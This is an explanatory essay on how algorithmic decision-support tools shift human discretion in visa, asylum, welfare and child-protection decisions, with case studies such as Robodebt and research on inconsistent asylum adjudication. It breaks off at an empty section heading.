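# Keeping human discretion in sensitive public decisions that use algorithmic tools

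## What is discretion in a public decision, and how can a tool change it?

In public administration, discretion is the freedom that officials have, within law and practice, to choose between outcomes or to judge whether a case meets an open-ended standard. A visa officer uses it to decide whether a visitor is likely to go home, and a social worker uses it to decide whether a child is safe with her parents. Governments have long argued about how much discretion officials should have. The argument now extends to decision-support tools, which are programs that sort, summarise, score or recommend but do not formally issue the decision. Agencies use these tools in asylum, visas, immigration detention, child protection, welfare and criminal justice, and nearly all of those agencies say that a person still decides.

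The value of that assurance depends on what the person had to judge before the tool was introduced and what she still has to judge afterwards.

### Freedom in fact and freedom in law

The American administrative lawyer Kenneth Culp Davis wrote in *Discretionary Justice* (1969) that an official has discretion if the "effective limits" on what he may do still allow him to choose between several courses of "action or inaction". Many later writers start from this definition, including Goldsmith and Yang (2025) in *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance*. The words "effective" and "inaction" matter most, because they extend the definition to choices not to act and to the freedom an official has because nobody checks. Schneider (1992), in *Discretion and Rules*, cites a field study in which police officers released roughly half of the people they suspected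 of crimes. The officers mostly worked without direct supervision, and their superiors had no simple way to find out what had happened in the street.

In *The Model of Rules*, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (1967) separated a strong sense of "discretion" from weaker ones. In the strong sense, as Schneider restates it, an official has consulted all the relevant legal materials and is still free to decide either way. In a weak sense, a standard binds the official, but she cannot apply it mechanically and has to use judgement. (In another weak sense, an official has the last word because no other official can reverse her.) A rule that a visa officer must be "satisfied" that a visitor will leave gives her weak discretion, so she may not refuse someone because she dislikes him. A rule that a minister may admit anyone he sees fit comes close to giving him strong discretion.

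A tool that predicts who will overstay might provide useful evidence when an official must apply a standard, because the official can get the answer wrong. When the law leaves the official a free choice, there is no fact to predict, and a tool that learns from past choices can only repeat them. But Schneider argues that hardly any important legal decision is free of discretion and hardly any leaves the decision-maker unchecked, so lawmakers usually choose between mixtures of discretion and constraint.

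### Why frontline officials have so much of it

The standard explanation comes from the American political scientist Michael Lipsky. His *Toward a Theory of Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1969) is about police officers, teachers and lower-court judges, whom he called "street-level bureaucrats". These frontline officials constantly deal with the public, work with considerable independence, and can greatly affect people's lives.

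Governments that try to curb this independence by writing more rules tend to fail, and *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (Lipsky, 1980) explains why. Welfare regulations in the United States were encyclopaedic and changed all the time, so staff could only apply them selectively, and a thicker rule book could leave a clerk with more choice. Some situations, such as hostile encounters with the police, are also too complicated to script in advance. And in some jobs the public wants officials to respond to the particular person. People want sentences to be equal, for example, but they also want judges to notice what is unusual about an offender. Lipsky adds that discretion also persists because it supports officials' self-regard and encourages clients to believe that the official controls their well-being.

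Lipsky describes serious limits on human judgement, though people sometimes cite his account in its favour. Frontline officials have too many cases and too little information, so they sort people into types. He mentions an observer of one American court who found that judges handled 72 per cent of the cases in a minute or less. He thought that officials at best invent tolerable forms of mass processing, and at worst fall back on favouritism and stereotypes. Anyone who compares a tool with "individual consideration by a person" should first check whether applicants were getting that consideration.

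More capacity will not necessarily lead to more consideration of each case. Lipsky compared public services to the Long Island Expressway, where each new lane drew new drivers until the traffic was as slow as before. Agencies often promise that software will free their officers for difficult cases, but if the comparison holds, the saved hours may go to handling more cases instead. Lipsky wrote before such software existed, so this is an extension of his argument rather than his own finding.

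### Where discretion goes when software arrives

Bovens and Zouridis (2002) claimed in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* that the official Lipsky described had disappeared from some agencies by the turn of the century. They distinguished three stages. In a street-level bureaucracy, officials deal with individual clients and have ample discretion. In a screen-level bureaucracy, officials still decide, but through a computer system that limits what they can enter and choose. In a system-level bureaucracy, software handles most cases from start to finish, and discretion moves to the system analysts and software designers, who become the key people. For example, a designer who defines what counts as income decides for all clients, without meeting them, a question that caseworkers used to decide one file at a time.

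Bovens and Zouridis limited the claim to some large executive agencies. Almost two decades later, Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020) applied the same label to organisations that use data science to plan where and how they intervene.

Legislators can also move discretion, before any programmer starts work. In 2018 the Danish government reached an agreement to simplify new laws so that computers could process cases, which meant using "objective criteria" instead of "subjective" ones. Petersen, Christensen and Hildebrandt (2020), in *The Role of Discretion in the Age of Automation*, think that the plan rested on a false picture of what officials do. In the Danish child protection services they studied, social workers reached their judgements by consulting each other and drawing on shared skill, not on one person's whim. This is good evidence of how the social workers reasoned, but weaker evidence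 that they reasoned well, since a group can share a prejudice.

Pääkkönen, Nelimarkka and colleagues (2020), in *Bureaucracy as a Lens for Analyzing and Designing Algorithmic Systems*, doubt that discretion simply moves from front-line officials to system designers. They borrow an argument from the sociologist Michel Crozier, who studied a state-owned industrial monopoly in France. Strict rules governed nearly everything in its factories, but no rule could predict when a machine would break down or specify how to repair it. Only the maintenance workers could make the repairs, which gave them a power over production that the organisation chart did not show. Pääkkönen and colleagues expect the same to happen with algorithms. A program cannot reflect on a new feature of a case while deciding it, and somebody can only correct the program later. Discretion therefore accumulates where uncertainty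 remains, with the people who handle the cases that do not fit.

Lipsky's book gives examples that don't involve computers. In December 1968 the Boston Housing Authority, under federal pressure to integrate its projects by race, stopped letting its staff choose who lived where. It would offer applicants homes only in the three projects with the highest vacancy ratios, and move anyone who refused those offers to the bottom of the list. Staff who wanted to protect their usual clientele of elderly poor whites told favoured applicants how to qualify as emergencies, mislaid other people's files, and failed to report empty flats. Doctors in veterans' hospitals used similar methods for a kinder purpose. The rules forbade them to treat outpatients, so they registered people as awaiting admission and treated them anyway.

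Goldsmith and Yang conclude that AI generally redistributes discretion across the levels of an organisation, from frontline staff to senior managers, rather than simply enlarging or shrinking it. Their paper is mainly conceptual, with a few illustrative cases. One is a system in Valencia that flags possible irregularities in public purchasing and leaves civil servants to interpret or dismiss the alerts. Putri and Syahrina provide broader evidence in *Automated Decision-Making and the Transformation of Bureaucratic Discretion*, a 2026 review of 21 case studies. They found that discretion shrank most in standardised work such as employment services and survived best in policing, although the policing result rests on one study.

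The two positions are compatible. Bovens and Zouridis are right about who sets the terms on which an agency treats most people, and their critics are right that someone lower down always has to deal with the remaining cases. But the critics' point should not reassure us. A clerk who loses a file has a power over the applicant that Davis would have called discretion, even though no legislature meant her to have it and a court is unlikely to see how she used it.

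### One visa file and five kinds of tool

An office that decides cases can use AI in five ways: to sort files, summarise them, score them, recommend an outcome, or make the decision. An invented case shows how much discretion each use leaves to the official.

A dressmaker applies for a visa to spend three weeks abroad for her sister's wedding. The officer must be "satisfied" that she will leave afterwards. The file contains a refusal from six years ago and a bank statement showing a large deposit made two weeks before she applied. Her business is unregistered, and her two children will stay at home with their father. The second page of a letter from her sister explains that the deposit is payment for the bridesmaids' dresses. Without any tool, the officer has to work out what the deposit means, whether the letter is believable, and how strong a reason the dressmaker's children and business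 give her to return. The officer also has to decide how sure to be, because the rule does not name a percentage.

In the first case, software only sorts the files, which is usually called triage. The dressmaker's file goes into a queue for close scrutiny because of the old refusal, while others go to a colleague who clears sixty a day. The officer formally keeps all her discretion, since she still decides every question in the file. But she knows which queue the file came from, and may see it as doubtful for that reason. Sorting also determines how much time each applicant gets. That could help the dressmaker, because an officer with a slow queue may have time to reach page two of the letter.

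When a tool summarises the file, the officer reads half a page listing a previous refusal, no registered employment and a large unexplained deposit. All of it is accurate except the word "unexplained". She can still judge the whole case, but on facts she did not select, and nothing in the summary would prompt her to look for the letter.

A scoring tool might give the dressmaker seven out of ten for risk. The officer now needs to know what the number measures. It could reflect how often similar applicants overstayed in the past, or how often earlier officers refused them, which is a different thing. The officer still has to judge what a fact about a group implies for this woman, and how much risk is compatible with being "satisfied". She could also now count the old refusal twice, because it has probably raised the score already and she may hold it against the dressmaker again.

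When the tool recommends, the officer sees the word "refuse". Somebody has set a cutoff, say at six, and so decided how sure she must be before she even opens the file. She can agree, or she can override the tool, which means departing from its recommendation. People usually use "human in the loop" to mean this arrangement, in which a person must act before the output takes effect. The term doesn't specify how much that person judges, so it covers both an officer who reads everything and one who just clicks "confirm".

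Two things can go wrong at this point. Automation bias is a psychological tendency to follow a tool's output even when other available information shows it is wrong. The officer would show this bias if she read the sister's letter but still refused because of the tool's output. Fettering is a legal fault in which an official applies a fixed rule, or someone else's view, where the law requires her to judge the case herself. The officer would commit it if she refused everyone above six as office routine, even if most of those refusals were correct. An officer who thinks the case through and then agrees with the tool does neither.

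If the tool decides, the refusal goes out without an officer seeing the file or judging the case. People exercised judgement earlier, when they chose the data and set the cut-off, and someone may exercise it later if the dressmaker complains and an official reopens the case. Lawyers call a decision solely automated when it has legal or similarly serious effects and no person takes a meaningful part in it.

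The five are not necessarily in order of how much discretion the official loses. An officer with a recommendation and the whole file may have more left to judge than an officer with no recommendation and a bad summary. A typology that Putri and Syahrina take from an earlier author, Boos, does imply such an order. It starts with algorithms that only prepare information, which leave humans in "full control", and moves through algorithms that suggest and algorithms that act unless somebody intervenes to algorithms that replace the official. The dressmaker's case suggests that "full control" overstates how much control humans keep when an algorithm prepares the information.

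### What makes a decision sensitive

Few people would object if the same software ranked applications for parking permits, partly because a wrong answer would do less harm. The dressmaker would miss a wedding, but a person whom an asylum officer wrongly disbelieves may be sent back to persecution. A child protection worker can do grave harm either by removing a child from a safe home or by leaving a child in a dangerous one.

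Another part is disagreement about what the right answer would be. Lipsky observed that the public wants officials to be impartial but also to show compassion in special circumstances, and that reformers restrict discretion in one period and expand it in the next. There is a similar dispute behind the word "satisfied". Someone has to decide how many honest visitors a country may turn away to stop one who would overstay, and better data on overstaying will not settle that question.

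The clients of frontline officials are mostly there because they have no choice, and Lipsky pointed out that poor people and members of minorities depend more on fair treatment by the state because they have fewer resources of their own. A visa applicant usually cannot vote in the country that refuses her, and may have no lawyer and not speak the language well enough to complain. This vulnerability is a reason to worry about a tool whose errors nobody will report, and an equally good reason to worry about an official with wide discretion, since the families whose files went missing in Boston were also in no position to object.

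## Why do officials and developers stress human judgement?

Officials began promising that people would still make the decisions soon after adopting algorithmic tools. In August 2016 Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, began giving its child-protection call screeners a risk score to help them respond to reports of suspected abuse or neglect. The following April, the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2017) reported that county officials were emphasising that the algorithm would assist human decisions, not replace them. Seven years later, the county's Department of Human Services, in *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (Allegheny County DHS, 2024), still described the tool as a complement to the judgement of staff, who make more than 80 screening decisions a day.

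The tools' developers use similar language. The developers of the Allegheny tool wrote that such tools "cannot and should not replace sound clinical judgment", in a passage quoted by Thea Snow in Nesta's *Human vs Machine*. GeoMatch, from Stanford's Immigration Policy Lab, recommends places where refugees might settle. According to Stanford Impact Labs' *Building Trustworthy AI to Support Migration Decisions*, placement officers may accept, change or disregard any recommendation, and the lab always requires a human in the loop. In *Human-Centric Decision Support Tools*, Ahani and Trapp (2021) promise much the same about Annie MOORE, a placement tool they helped build for the American resettlement agency HIAS.

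Forster (2022), in *Refugee protection in the artificial intelligence era*, a paper for the think tank Chatham House, saw a shift in policy thinking from replacing human expertise to augmenting it. Australian officials had stated publicly that a human would make the final determination even where AI informed it. British officials had given evidence that they did not use risk profiling to make solely automated immigration decisions. Companies, too, often developed border-security products on the condition that these would only advise a human decision-maker. (That last point is a report about suppliers and not a statement by one, so it tells us little about their reasons.)

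In 2002, Bovens and Zouridis described agencies where software handled most cases from start to finish, so a shift towards human judgement would have been a real change. But Forster was describing what officials said and planned, and Allegheny County had been stressing human judgement since at least 2017.

### A promise that has grown along with the tools

Canada's government has made the promise in the most detail. In November 2024 it told parliament, in a written answer on openparliament.ca, that the tools used by Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), the federal immigration department, could not refuse an application or recommend a refusal. IRCC published its first AI strategy in February 2026 (Moosapeta and Shank, 2026, *Canada’s immigration department has published its first-ever AI strategy*). The *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* repeats the rule on refusals and adds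 that the department is not looking to adopt "fully autonomous AI".

The rule on refusals allows a good deal of automation. A briefing for the immigration minister, IRCC's *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions* (2026), explains that the department's models automatically approve the eligibility part of some straightforward applications. In those cases, software replaces an officer's judgement on eligibility. The department started in 2018 with online visitor visas from China and India, extended the models to all other countries in 2022, and by May 2024 covered all applications to sponsor a spouse or partner. IRCC reports that it has used this kind of automation to assess more than 7 million applications.

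The strategy also lists triage and summaries among everyday administrative tasks that are "not part of the decision-making process". In the invented visa case, however, the queue determined how long an officer spent on the dressmaker's file, so she could reasonably argue that triage was part of the decision.

Britain has also been adding tools. In 2025 its government urged the public sector to "rapidly pilot and scale AI" (Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues, *Fault Lines*, 2026). In *Immigration AI in 2025* (2025), the immigration lawyer Amit Kapadia lists a system with a caseload of about 41,000 that recommends enforcement action against people facing removal, and a planned trial of software that estimates asylum seekers' ages from their faces. But the sociologist Derya Ozkul, who studied such systems across Europe, said in Context's *Algorithms tested on migrants should worry citizens too* that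 no country had automated the asylum decision itself, although tools that help caseworkers were spreading.

Officials have kept promising human judgement while adopting more software, so their reasons for promising it must be compatible with wanting the tools.

### Doubt that a tool can understand the case

The reason officials and developers give most readily is that software misses things. Harpreet Kochhar, the senior civil servant at IRCC, writes in his foreword to the strategy that AI "lacks nuanced understanding and ethical judgment". Stanford Impact Labs reports that the GeoMatch team believes no model can fully capture what a placement decision requires.

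These statements combine two doubts, one about missing facts and one about judgement. The first is easier to check. *Dynamic Placement in Refugee Resettlement* (2021), which describes a later version of Annie MOORE, calls it "crucial" that staff can override the tool when they know of needs outside the model. Ahani and Trapp give the example of a family and a town that the tool may mark as a mismatch because nobody there speaks the family's language, although a staff member knows that people there speak a similar enough one. She can drag the family to that town on her screen, lock the choice, and have the program rearrange everyone else around it. The work the developers put into this feature suggests that they meant what they said.

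But developers can often add a missing fact to the tool. One American agency that used GeoMatch kept a separate spreadsheet of recent placements to avoid overwhelming any one town. When the Stanford team found out, it added those numbers to the tool. Software has also become much better at reading. A current language model can read the letter from the dressmaker's sister, which a program limited to coded fields would have missed. If missing facts were the only reason for human judgement, the case for it would weaken each year.

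The doubt about ethical judgement doesn't weaken in that way, because it concerns what to do once the facts are known. The Allegheny developers also seem to have had something other than accuracy in mind. In the sentence Nesta quotes, they say experts now generally agree that statistical tools predict maltreatment better than clinical judgement alone, yet they insist that the tools must not replace it. Snow's own explanation is that an experienced social worker may recognise something rare that a statistical tool would be very unlikely to pick up, such as acute psychosis in a parent on the telephone.

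Neither doubt explains why Canada's immigration department, IRCC, separates approvals from refusals. Some refusals need hardly any understanding, for example when an applicant plainly lacks a required document, while some approvals need a lot. A department that worried only about understanding would separate easy cases from hard ones, so IRCC must also care about who gets hurt by a mistake, or who might sue.

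### The wish for somebody to answer for the decision

Chatham House linked the shift towards assistance to a feeling that a human or an institution should remain accountable and liable for outcomes. Canadian officials make a similar point but give two different answers about who is accountable. The AI Charter in the IRCC strategy makes the department "responsible for everything AI does", while the minister's briefing includes a suggested reply that trained officers make all refusals and "remain accountable for outcomes".

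Whether the department or the officer is answerable affects what arrangement is needed. If the department is answerable, it needs records, an appeal route and tools whose results it can explain. It could have all of these without an officer in every case, just as an employer can be liable for a machine that nobody was operating. If the officer is answerable, she must have made the decision herself, and it would be unfair to hold her to account for a refusal she had no time to examine. Accountability is a good reason to put somebody in charge of the system, but requiring a person in each case also depends on a separate moral claim that each applicant is owed individual consideration by a human being.

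People inside the British system are less confident than official statements suggest. In the summer of 2025, Lyu and colleagues interviewed 17 policymakers, practitioners and charity staff, mainly about council services for children with special educational needs. The researchers identified five main problems, including gaps in human accountability. Participants also described council staff secretly putting case notes into ChatGPT, and one counted more than a thousand users a month on a council's network. A council cannot credibly promise that a named person answers for each use of AI if it doesn't know about every use. The interviews are only indirect evidence of this motive, because the researchers asked about responsible AI in general and not why officials stress human judgement.

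### Staying on the right side of the law

European data protection law, among others, restricts solely automated decisions, so an agency that can say a person decided may avoid the restriction. When British officials deny that immigration decisions are "solely automated", they use the same phrase as the law. Lawyers may have helped write the denial, but that is an inference from the shared wording, and none of the officials described here gives avoiding the law as a reason for stressing human judgement.

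A Chatham House paper comes closest to describing a legal motive. It reports that Canadian and Australian immigration authorities explored automating only "neutral" or "positive" decisions, on the logic that people have no reason to seek review if a tool never harms their legal position. This motive explains Canada's distinction between approvals and refusals much better than doubts about understanding do.

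But Canadian law did not require the department to leave refusals to humans. The minister's briefing cites section 186.1 of the Immigration and Refugee Protection Act as permission to use automated systems to make a decision, and it mentions no exception for refusals. IRCC could presumably have automated some refusals and defended them in court. It chose not to as a matter of policy, which a later minister could change without asking parliament.

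Officials who promise human review may also have a more respectable legal reason, which is to obey a court ruling. In 2017, for example, the European Court of Justice examined a planned agreement to send airline passenger data to Canada and called for a person to re-examine any automated match before the authorities acted against a passenger.

Promising that a human will make the final decision is not a reliable legal defence for using an algorithmic tool. Chatham House describes a Dutch case about a system that selected welfare recipients for human investigators to look into. The court found a violation of the right to privacy even though the tool did not make the final decision.

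### What three failures taught

The three scandals that people most often cite to explain the emphasis on human judgement do not all show a need for it.

The British Home Office used a tool to sort visa applications into red, amber and green categories, with nationality as one of the main factors. The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants and the campaign group Foxglove challenged it in court, and critics called it "speedy boarding for white people". In August 2020 the Home Office agreed to scrap the tool before a court had ruled, while denying that it was biased. According to Kapadia, the department promised to assess how future systems would affect equality, to leave nationality out of the replacement, and to be more open. It did not need to promise that officers would decide applications, because they already did so after the tool had sorted them.

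From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government ran a debt-recovery scheme known as Robodebt. It took a person's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights, and compared the result with what they had told the welfare office. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits. The calculation gave her A$1,000 of income in every fortnight, even those in which she had truthfully reported none, so she appeared to owe money. Staff had previously checked such mismatches by hand, but under the scheme recipients had to disprove the debt themselves. The government conceded in court in 2019 that one of these debts was unlawful, and the scheme turned out to have wrongly claimed more than A$1.7 billion from over 400,000 people.

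This failure best fits the popular lesson, because the scheme removed the people who might have noticed the problem. But the royal commission that reported on it in 2023 found that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging did not fit the legislation. A caseworker ordered to apply the average would not have fixed this legal problem. The commission recommended, among other things, a proper legal framework for automation in government services.

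In the Dutch childcare-benefits scandal, the tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters over roughly a decade. It made many of them repay all the benefit they had received, sometimes over a small paperwork mistake. The authority chose whom to check partly by using a risk model that counted not having Dutch nationality as a sign of risk. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), a civil servant reviewed the high-risk cases but got no information about why the model had picked them. Officials also believed that the law required full repayment, and the highest administrative court agreed with them until 2019. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021. The parents had needed officials with reliable information and the freedom to be lenient, which a rule requiring human involvement did not provide.

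The timing also suggests that the scandals are not a general explanation. Allegheny officials were promising human judgement more than three years before the Home Office withdrew its tool. IRCC's 2026 strategy refers to AI systems that perpetuated bias and mistrust, but only in general terms. Scandals have probably made officials more careful about how they describe their systems. But if Kapadia is right that the Home Office has relied more on algorithms since 2020, scandals have not made it use fewer of them. Kapadia is an advocate for applicants and relies partly on press reports, but the systems he lists are specific enough to check.

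### Winning over the staff

One motive, which the developers have stated themselves, is to ease staff fears about the technology. Ahani and Trapp say that people commonly fear becoming irrelevant or being replaced by technology. They advise designers to address this fear at the very start and to keep reassuring staff that the tool will assist them. Without trust, they argue, staff will not adopt a tool, and its analysis will be "for naught".

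Other developers and agencies act as if they agree. Angie Delevoye, a data scientist on GeoMatch, says in Immigration Policy Lab's *Streamlining Refugee Resettlement* that the aim was a tool that placement officers "would fully own". In Allegheny County, evaluators interviewed call screeners before the launch and surveyed them twice afterwards. Allegheny County DHS's *Allegheny County Predictive Risk Modeling Tool Implementation* (2019) records their finding that the county had made a considerable effort to inform staff and outsiders. The Canadian minister's briefing includes a line saying that job cuts at IRCC are not linked to AI tools, which suggests that some people were worried they were.

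The fear that staff will ignore a tool is reasonable. Snow mentions that the American military spent millions of dollars on decision tools for commanders in the 1970s and 1980s, then abandoned them because nobody used them. She recommends giving users "a sense of control", citing evidence that people are more willing to use an algorithm if they can modify it even slightly.

That advice should make us a little uneasy. A small adjustment that changes nothing important can give staff a sense of control, and staff who feel in charge may follow a tool more willingly than staff who resent it. Staff who use Annie MOORE have real control, since they can move any family. But an agency that only wants staff to feel in control has no reason to check whether they actually make the decisions.

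### Protection for ministers and suppliers

Officials and developers may stress human judgement to protect themselves. If a person always decides, a minister can deny that a machine turned somebody away, and a supplier can say that its tool only gave advice.

Nobody says they stress human judgement because doing so is useful in public, so the evidence comes from documents and researchers' interpretations of them. The IRCC briefing is a script for the minister to use in parliament. It includes the line "Our tools do not refuse applications" under the heading "Suggested Response", and another line to use "if pressed". In its strategy, the department plans a programme of engagement to promote its responsible use of AI and strengthen its reputation for innovation. These documents show that the government finds the promise of human judgement useful in public. They do not show that the promise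 is insincere, because a department with a good policy would also want its minister to mention it.

*Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) examines a public register entry for Avola, a tool that helps caseworkers decide on benefits. The entry states that a caseworker has the final say, which the researchers call "a comforting but shaky reassurance" that may hide bias, opacity and pressure from managers. They are interpreting how the text might affect citizens, and do not claim to know why officials wrote it. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator tends to take the blame, however little control that person had. Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, argues that rules requiring human oversight can legitimise bad tools.

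The wish to avoid blame can explain almost anything, which limits its value as an explanation. In August 2020, the month the Home Office gave up its visa tool, British school pupils were protesting about exam grades that an algorithm had adjusted. Boris Johnson, then prime minister, blamed a "mutant algorithm". If politicians can protect themselves by blaming either software or officials, their wish for protection doesn't explain which they choose.

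An agency's efforts are better evidence of why it stresses human judgement. If it only wants protection from blame, it needs no more than an official's name on the decision, but if it believes its officials have information the tool lacks, it will give them the means to disagree and want to know when they do. The GeoMatch team trains placement officers in what the tool leaves out and studies the cases in which they override it, according to Stanford Impact Labs. Allegheny County withholds the score from the caseworkers who investigate a family, so that it cannot bias their findings. IRCC teaches officers that an application is not suspect just because a model failed to approve it. All of this comes from the organisations' own accounts, but each step takes effort and would be unnecessary if a signature were enough. The British removals system, by Kapadia's account of press reports, makes disagreeing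 harder than agreeing, since an official can accept its recommendation with one click but must explain a rejection in writing.

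## Which decisions should be left to human judgement?

Officials may be right to promise human judgement even if they do so partly to protect themselves. Several serious arguments support it, but not all of them support the same arrangement. Some require a person to read every file, while others require only that people with public authority write the rules a computer applies.

### Attention to the particular case

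Many defenders of human judgement hold that everyone deserves a decision based on their own circumstances. Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, calls this individual justice, which means assessing each case on its merits, without comparing it to earlier cases or generalising from them. Binns argues that only human judgement can meaningfully provide it. The argument assumes that rule-makers cannot foresee every circumstance that ought to matter, and that a tool trained on past cases will miss whatever those cases did not contain. It also assumes that a person can notice an unforeseen circumstance and see why it matters. A person should assess the case if overlooking such a circumstance could do grave harm.

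Geddes (2022), in *The Death of the Legal Subject*, applies similar reasoning to courts. She writes that judges have traditionally earned trust by examining the individual closely, whereas a predictive algorithm's authority comes from patterns in a population. She thinks the two approaches are incompatible.

Categories can cause the same trouble without any AI. Aid agencies in Jordan compare refugee households using the Vulnerability Assessment Framework, which covers factors such as income, debt, health, housing and the burden of caring for relatives. In the Undark opinion piece *How AI May Reshape Humanitarian Decisions About Refugees*, the researcher Mona Hedaya warns that hardship outside such categories may be harder to act on, even when it is urgent. An official who is only allowed to fill in the form has this problem too, so the argument supports not just employing officials but also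 letting them look beyond the form.

People cannot meet Binns's definition if it is taken literally. The officer who distrusted the dressmaker's bank deposit was generalising from other applicants, and experienced officials are valuable largely because they have seen so many cases. A more defensible version is that a person can drop a generalisation once she sees why it does not fit a case. The officer could do that only if she had time to read the letter explaining that the money was for bridesmaids' dresses.

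Much of the judgement in welfare casework happens before anyone reaches a formal decision. *Detective Work and Invisible Assessments* (Volckmar-Eeg and Andresen, 2025) draws on fieldwork in local offices of Nav, the Norwegian welfare agency. Caseworkers there searched for clues by comparing several sources, and made many small judgements about what each detail meant. They often did not write down why they had looked where they did, so a tool trained on their files would not learn how they decided what was worth recording.

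Danish child protection law leaves similar gaps. It requires a social worker to finish examining a child's situation within four months, which needs no interpretation. It also requires her to make the examination no more comprehensive than necessary for its purpose, and to cover "any other matters of relevance", but it gives no criteria for judging either.

These findings also support the critics of discretion. If caseworkers do not record their reasoning, a supervisor cannot check it. One social worker whom Petersen and colleagues interviewed in Denmark sorted her profession into colours: blue for people who like structure, green for people who throw in ideas, and red for the "socially minded". She added that she was not blue. A family might reasonably want to know which type of social worker it has been assigned. Petersen and colleagues also cite research on Spanish child protection, where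 social workers used similar criteria but disagreed about how much weight to give them.

### Reasons, responsibility and mercy

Officials owe an explanation to anyone who loses her home, her child or her safety because of their decision. The explanation should give the reasons that actually led to the decision, because otherwise she could rebut all of them without changing it. A risk score cannot supply such reasons. Its designers may be able to list the features that raised it, but a feature that predicts an outcome does not necessarily justify the decision. A person therefore has to consider the case and reach a judgement about it.

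Officials often fall short of this standard too. The Norwegian caseworkers left part of their reasoning out of the file, and the British charity Asylum Aid complains that many asylum decisions are poorly reasoned and do not engage properly with the evidence. A simple published rule meets it better than either an official or a score. If an agency refuses a grant because the applicant earns more than the limit, that is the whole reason, and she can check it against her payslip. The duty to give reasons is therefore a strong objection to opaque scores but not to automating clear rules.

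The argument from moral responsibility goes further and holds that the state should not seriously harm anyone unless some person has considered what the harm will be and decided that it is justified. Punishing a minister afterwards is not enough. Only a person can be ashamed of a decision or refuse to sign it, and officials who refuse can slow down an unjust policy. But they can also obstruct a just one, as the Boston housing staff did when they mislaid files to keep their projects white. The argument also depends on the official knowing the case, and someone who signs sixty denials a day has not considered the harm in any of them.

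Mercy is the hardest decision to delegate to a machine, because it means treating someone less harshly than the rules allow when they have no right to such leniency. A rule that forgave everyone in the same position would turn mercy into an entitlement. Criminal sentencing is the usual example, and *Artificial Administration in Action* contrasts the moral judgement it involves with the bureaucratic rationality of software. The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal showed that benefit officials also need the discretion to be merciful.

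Human discretion can be unfair because officials may sympathise more readily with some people than with others. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007), a large study of American asylum decisions, found that applicants were significantly more likely to be granted asylum if they also sought protection for a spouse or child. The three law professors suggest several explanations, including that judges sympathise with families, find them more believable, or suspect single people of fraud. If sympathy is part of the reason, a single man in equal danger is less likely to be granted asylum because he is alone.

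### Authority over contested values

People disagree about how many genuine refugees a country may turn away to stop a false claim, and that dispute is over values, like the one behind the word "satisfied" in the dressmaker's case. In a democracy, people whom voters can remove should therefore make the decision, rather than a supplier who sets a threshold and keeps it secret.

This is a good argument for public control, but a poor one for leaving the choice to frontline officials, since voters cannot remove a caseworker either. It may favour a precise rule that a legislature has debated. Defenders of discretion can answer that legislators sometimes choose vague words so that officials and courts can work out the details as cases arise. A caseworker who interprets "persecution" then has democratic authority to do so within the limits that legislators and courts have set, but not to replace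 their policy with her own.

### Unlike results in like cases

The case against discretion starts from the equally basic idea that people in the same position should get the same answer. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues tested how far American asylum decisions met this standard. Their data included 133,000 decisions by 884 asylum officers, who interview people applying on their own initiative, and 140,000 decisions by 225 immigration judges, who hear cases referred by asylum officers and cases of people facing removal.

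Clerks assigned files at random to the asylum officers in each regional office. Officers in the same office therefore saw roughly the same mix of cases and should have granted asylum at roughly the same rate. The researchers compared only claims from countries whose nationals often succeed. They counted an officer as an outlier if her grant rate was more than 50 per cent above or below the office average. In an office that granted 40 per cent of claims, an outlier granted fewer than 20 per cent or more than 60 per cent.

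In the most consistent office, 2 per cent of officers were outliers, and in the least consistent, 51 per cent were. These figures slightly exaggerate the contrast, because the threshold for counting as an outlier depended on the office's average. The most consistent office had an average of 62 per cent, so an officer had to differ by 31 points, while the least consistent had an average of 26 per cent, so 13 points was enough. But two other offices with similar averages, 35 and 38 per cent, still differed widely in their shares of outliers, which were 6 and 35 per cent. Luck does not explain the result in the least consistent office either. The study included officers with as few as 50 cases, and a rough calculation suggests that a perfectly average officer there with that many cases would have been an outlier about one time in 25.

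Immigration judges differed even more. In the Miami court, one judge granted asylum to 5 per cent of Colombian applicants and another to 88 per cent. Nationally, female judges granted asylum at a rate 44 per cent higher than male judges did. Judges who had worked for the immigration enforcement authorities granted asylum less often, and the longer they had worked there, the less often they granted it.

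Ramji-Nogales and colleagues had expected experienced adjudicators to agree fairly closely on whether a story, if true, met the legal test. They expected them to disagree more on whether the story was true, which is harder to judge. Their figures cannot show how much of the difference between adjudicators came from each question.

The statisticians Auerbach and Sobel (2026), in *Measuring Public Institutions and their Agents*, think *Refugee Roulette* proves less than its title suggests. Judges may hear different kinds of cases, so a low grant rate may reflect weak claims rather than a harsh judge. Grant rates also don't show how often judges would disagree about the same case. Two judges who each grant half their claims could agree about every applicant or about none. When Auerbach and Sobel reanalysed claims from 2007 to 2014 using fairer comparisons between judges, they found limited disparity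 and substantial potential agreement.

This criticism can explain the Miami figures only if the two judges had very different cases. If both had heard the same hundred Colombians, one would have granted 5 claims and the other 88, so they would have disagreed about at least 83 people. Auerbach and Sobel also studied judges in later years, not the asylum officers to whom clerks had assigned files at random. Their estimates of agreement depend on assumptions, because only one judge decides each case and the records omit much of the evidence that judge saw. They give good reason to doubt that the typical applicant faces a lottery, but no good reason to doubt that some applicants did.

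A bolder claim, that the outcome of a U.S. asylum case depends mostly on politics and the judge and not on the merits, deserves more scepticism. Raman, Vera and Manna (2022) make it in *Bias, Consistency, and Partisanship in U.S. Asylum Cases*, using data on almost 6 million immigration proceedings. They report that two measures, one of the political climate and one of how often a judge agrees with colleagues, explain 58.54 per cent of the variation in decisions. But they had no data on the merits of any case. They also calculated the political measure partly from the decisions themselves, so it is less surprising that the measure helps to explain them.

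### Decisions that are simply poor

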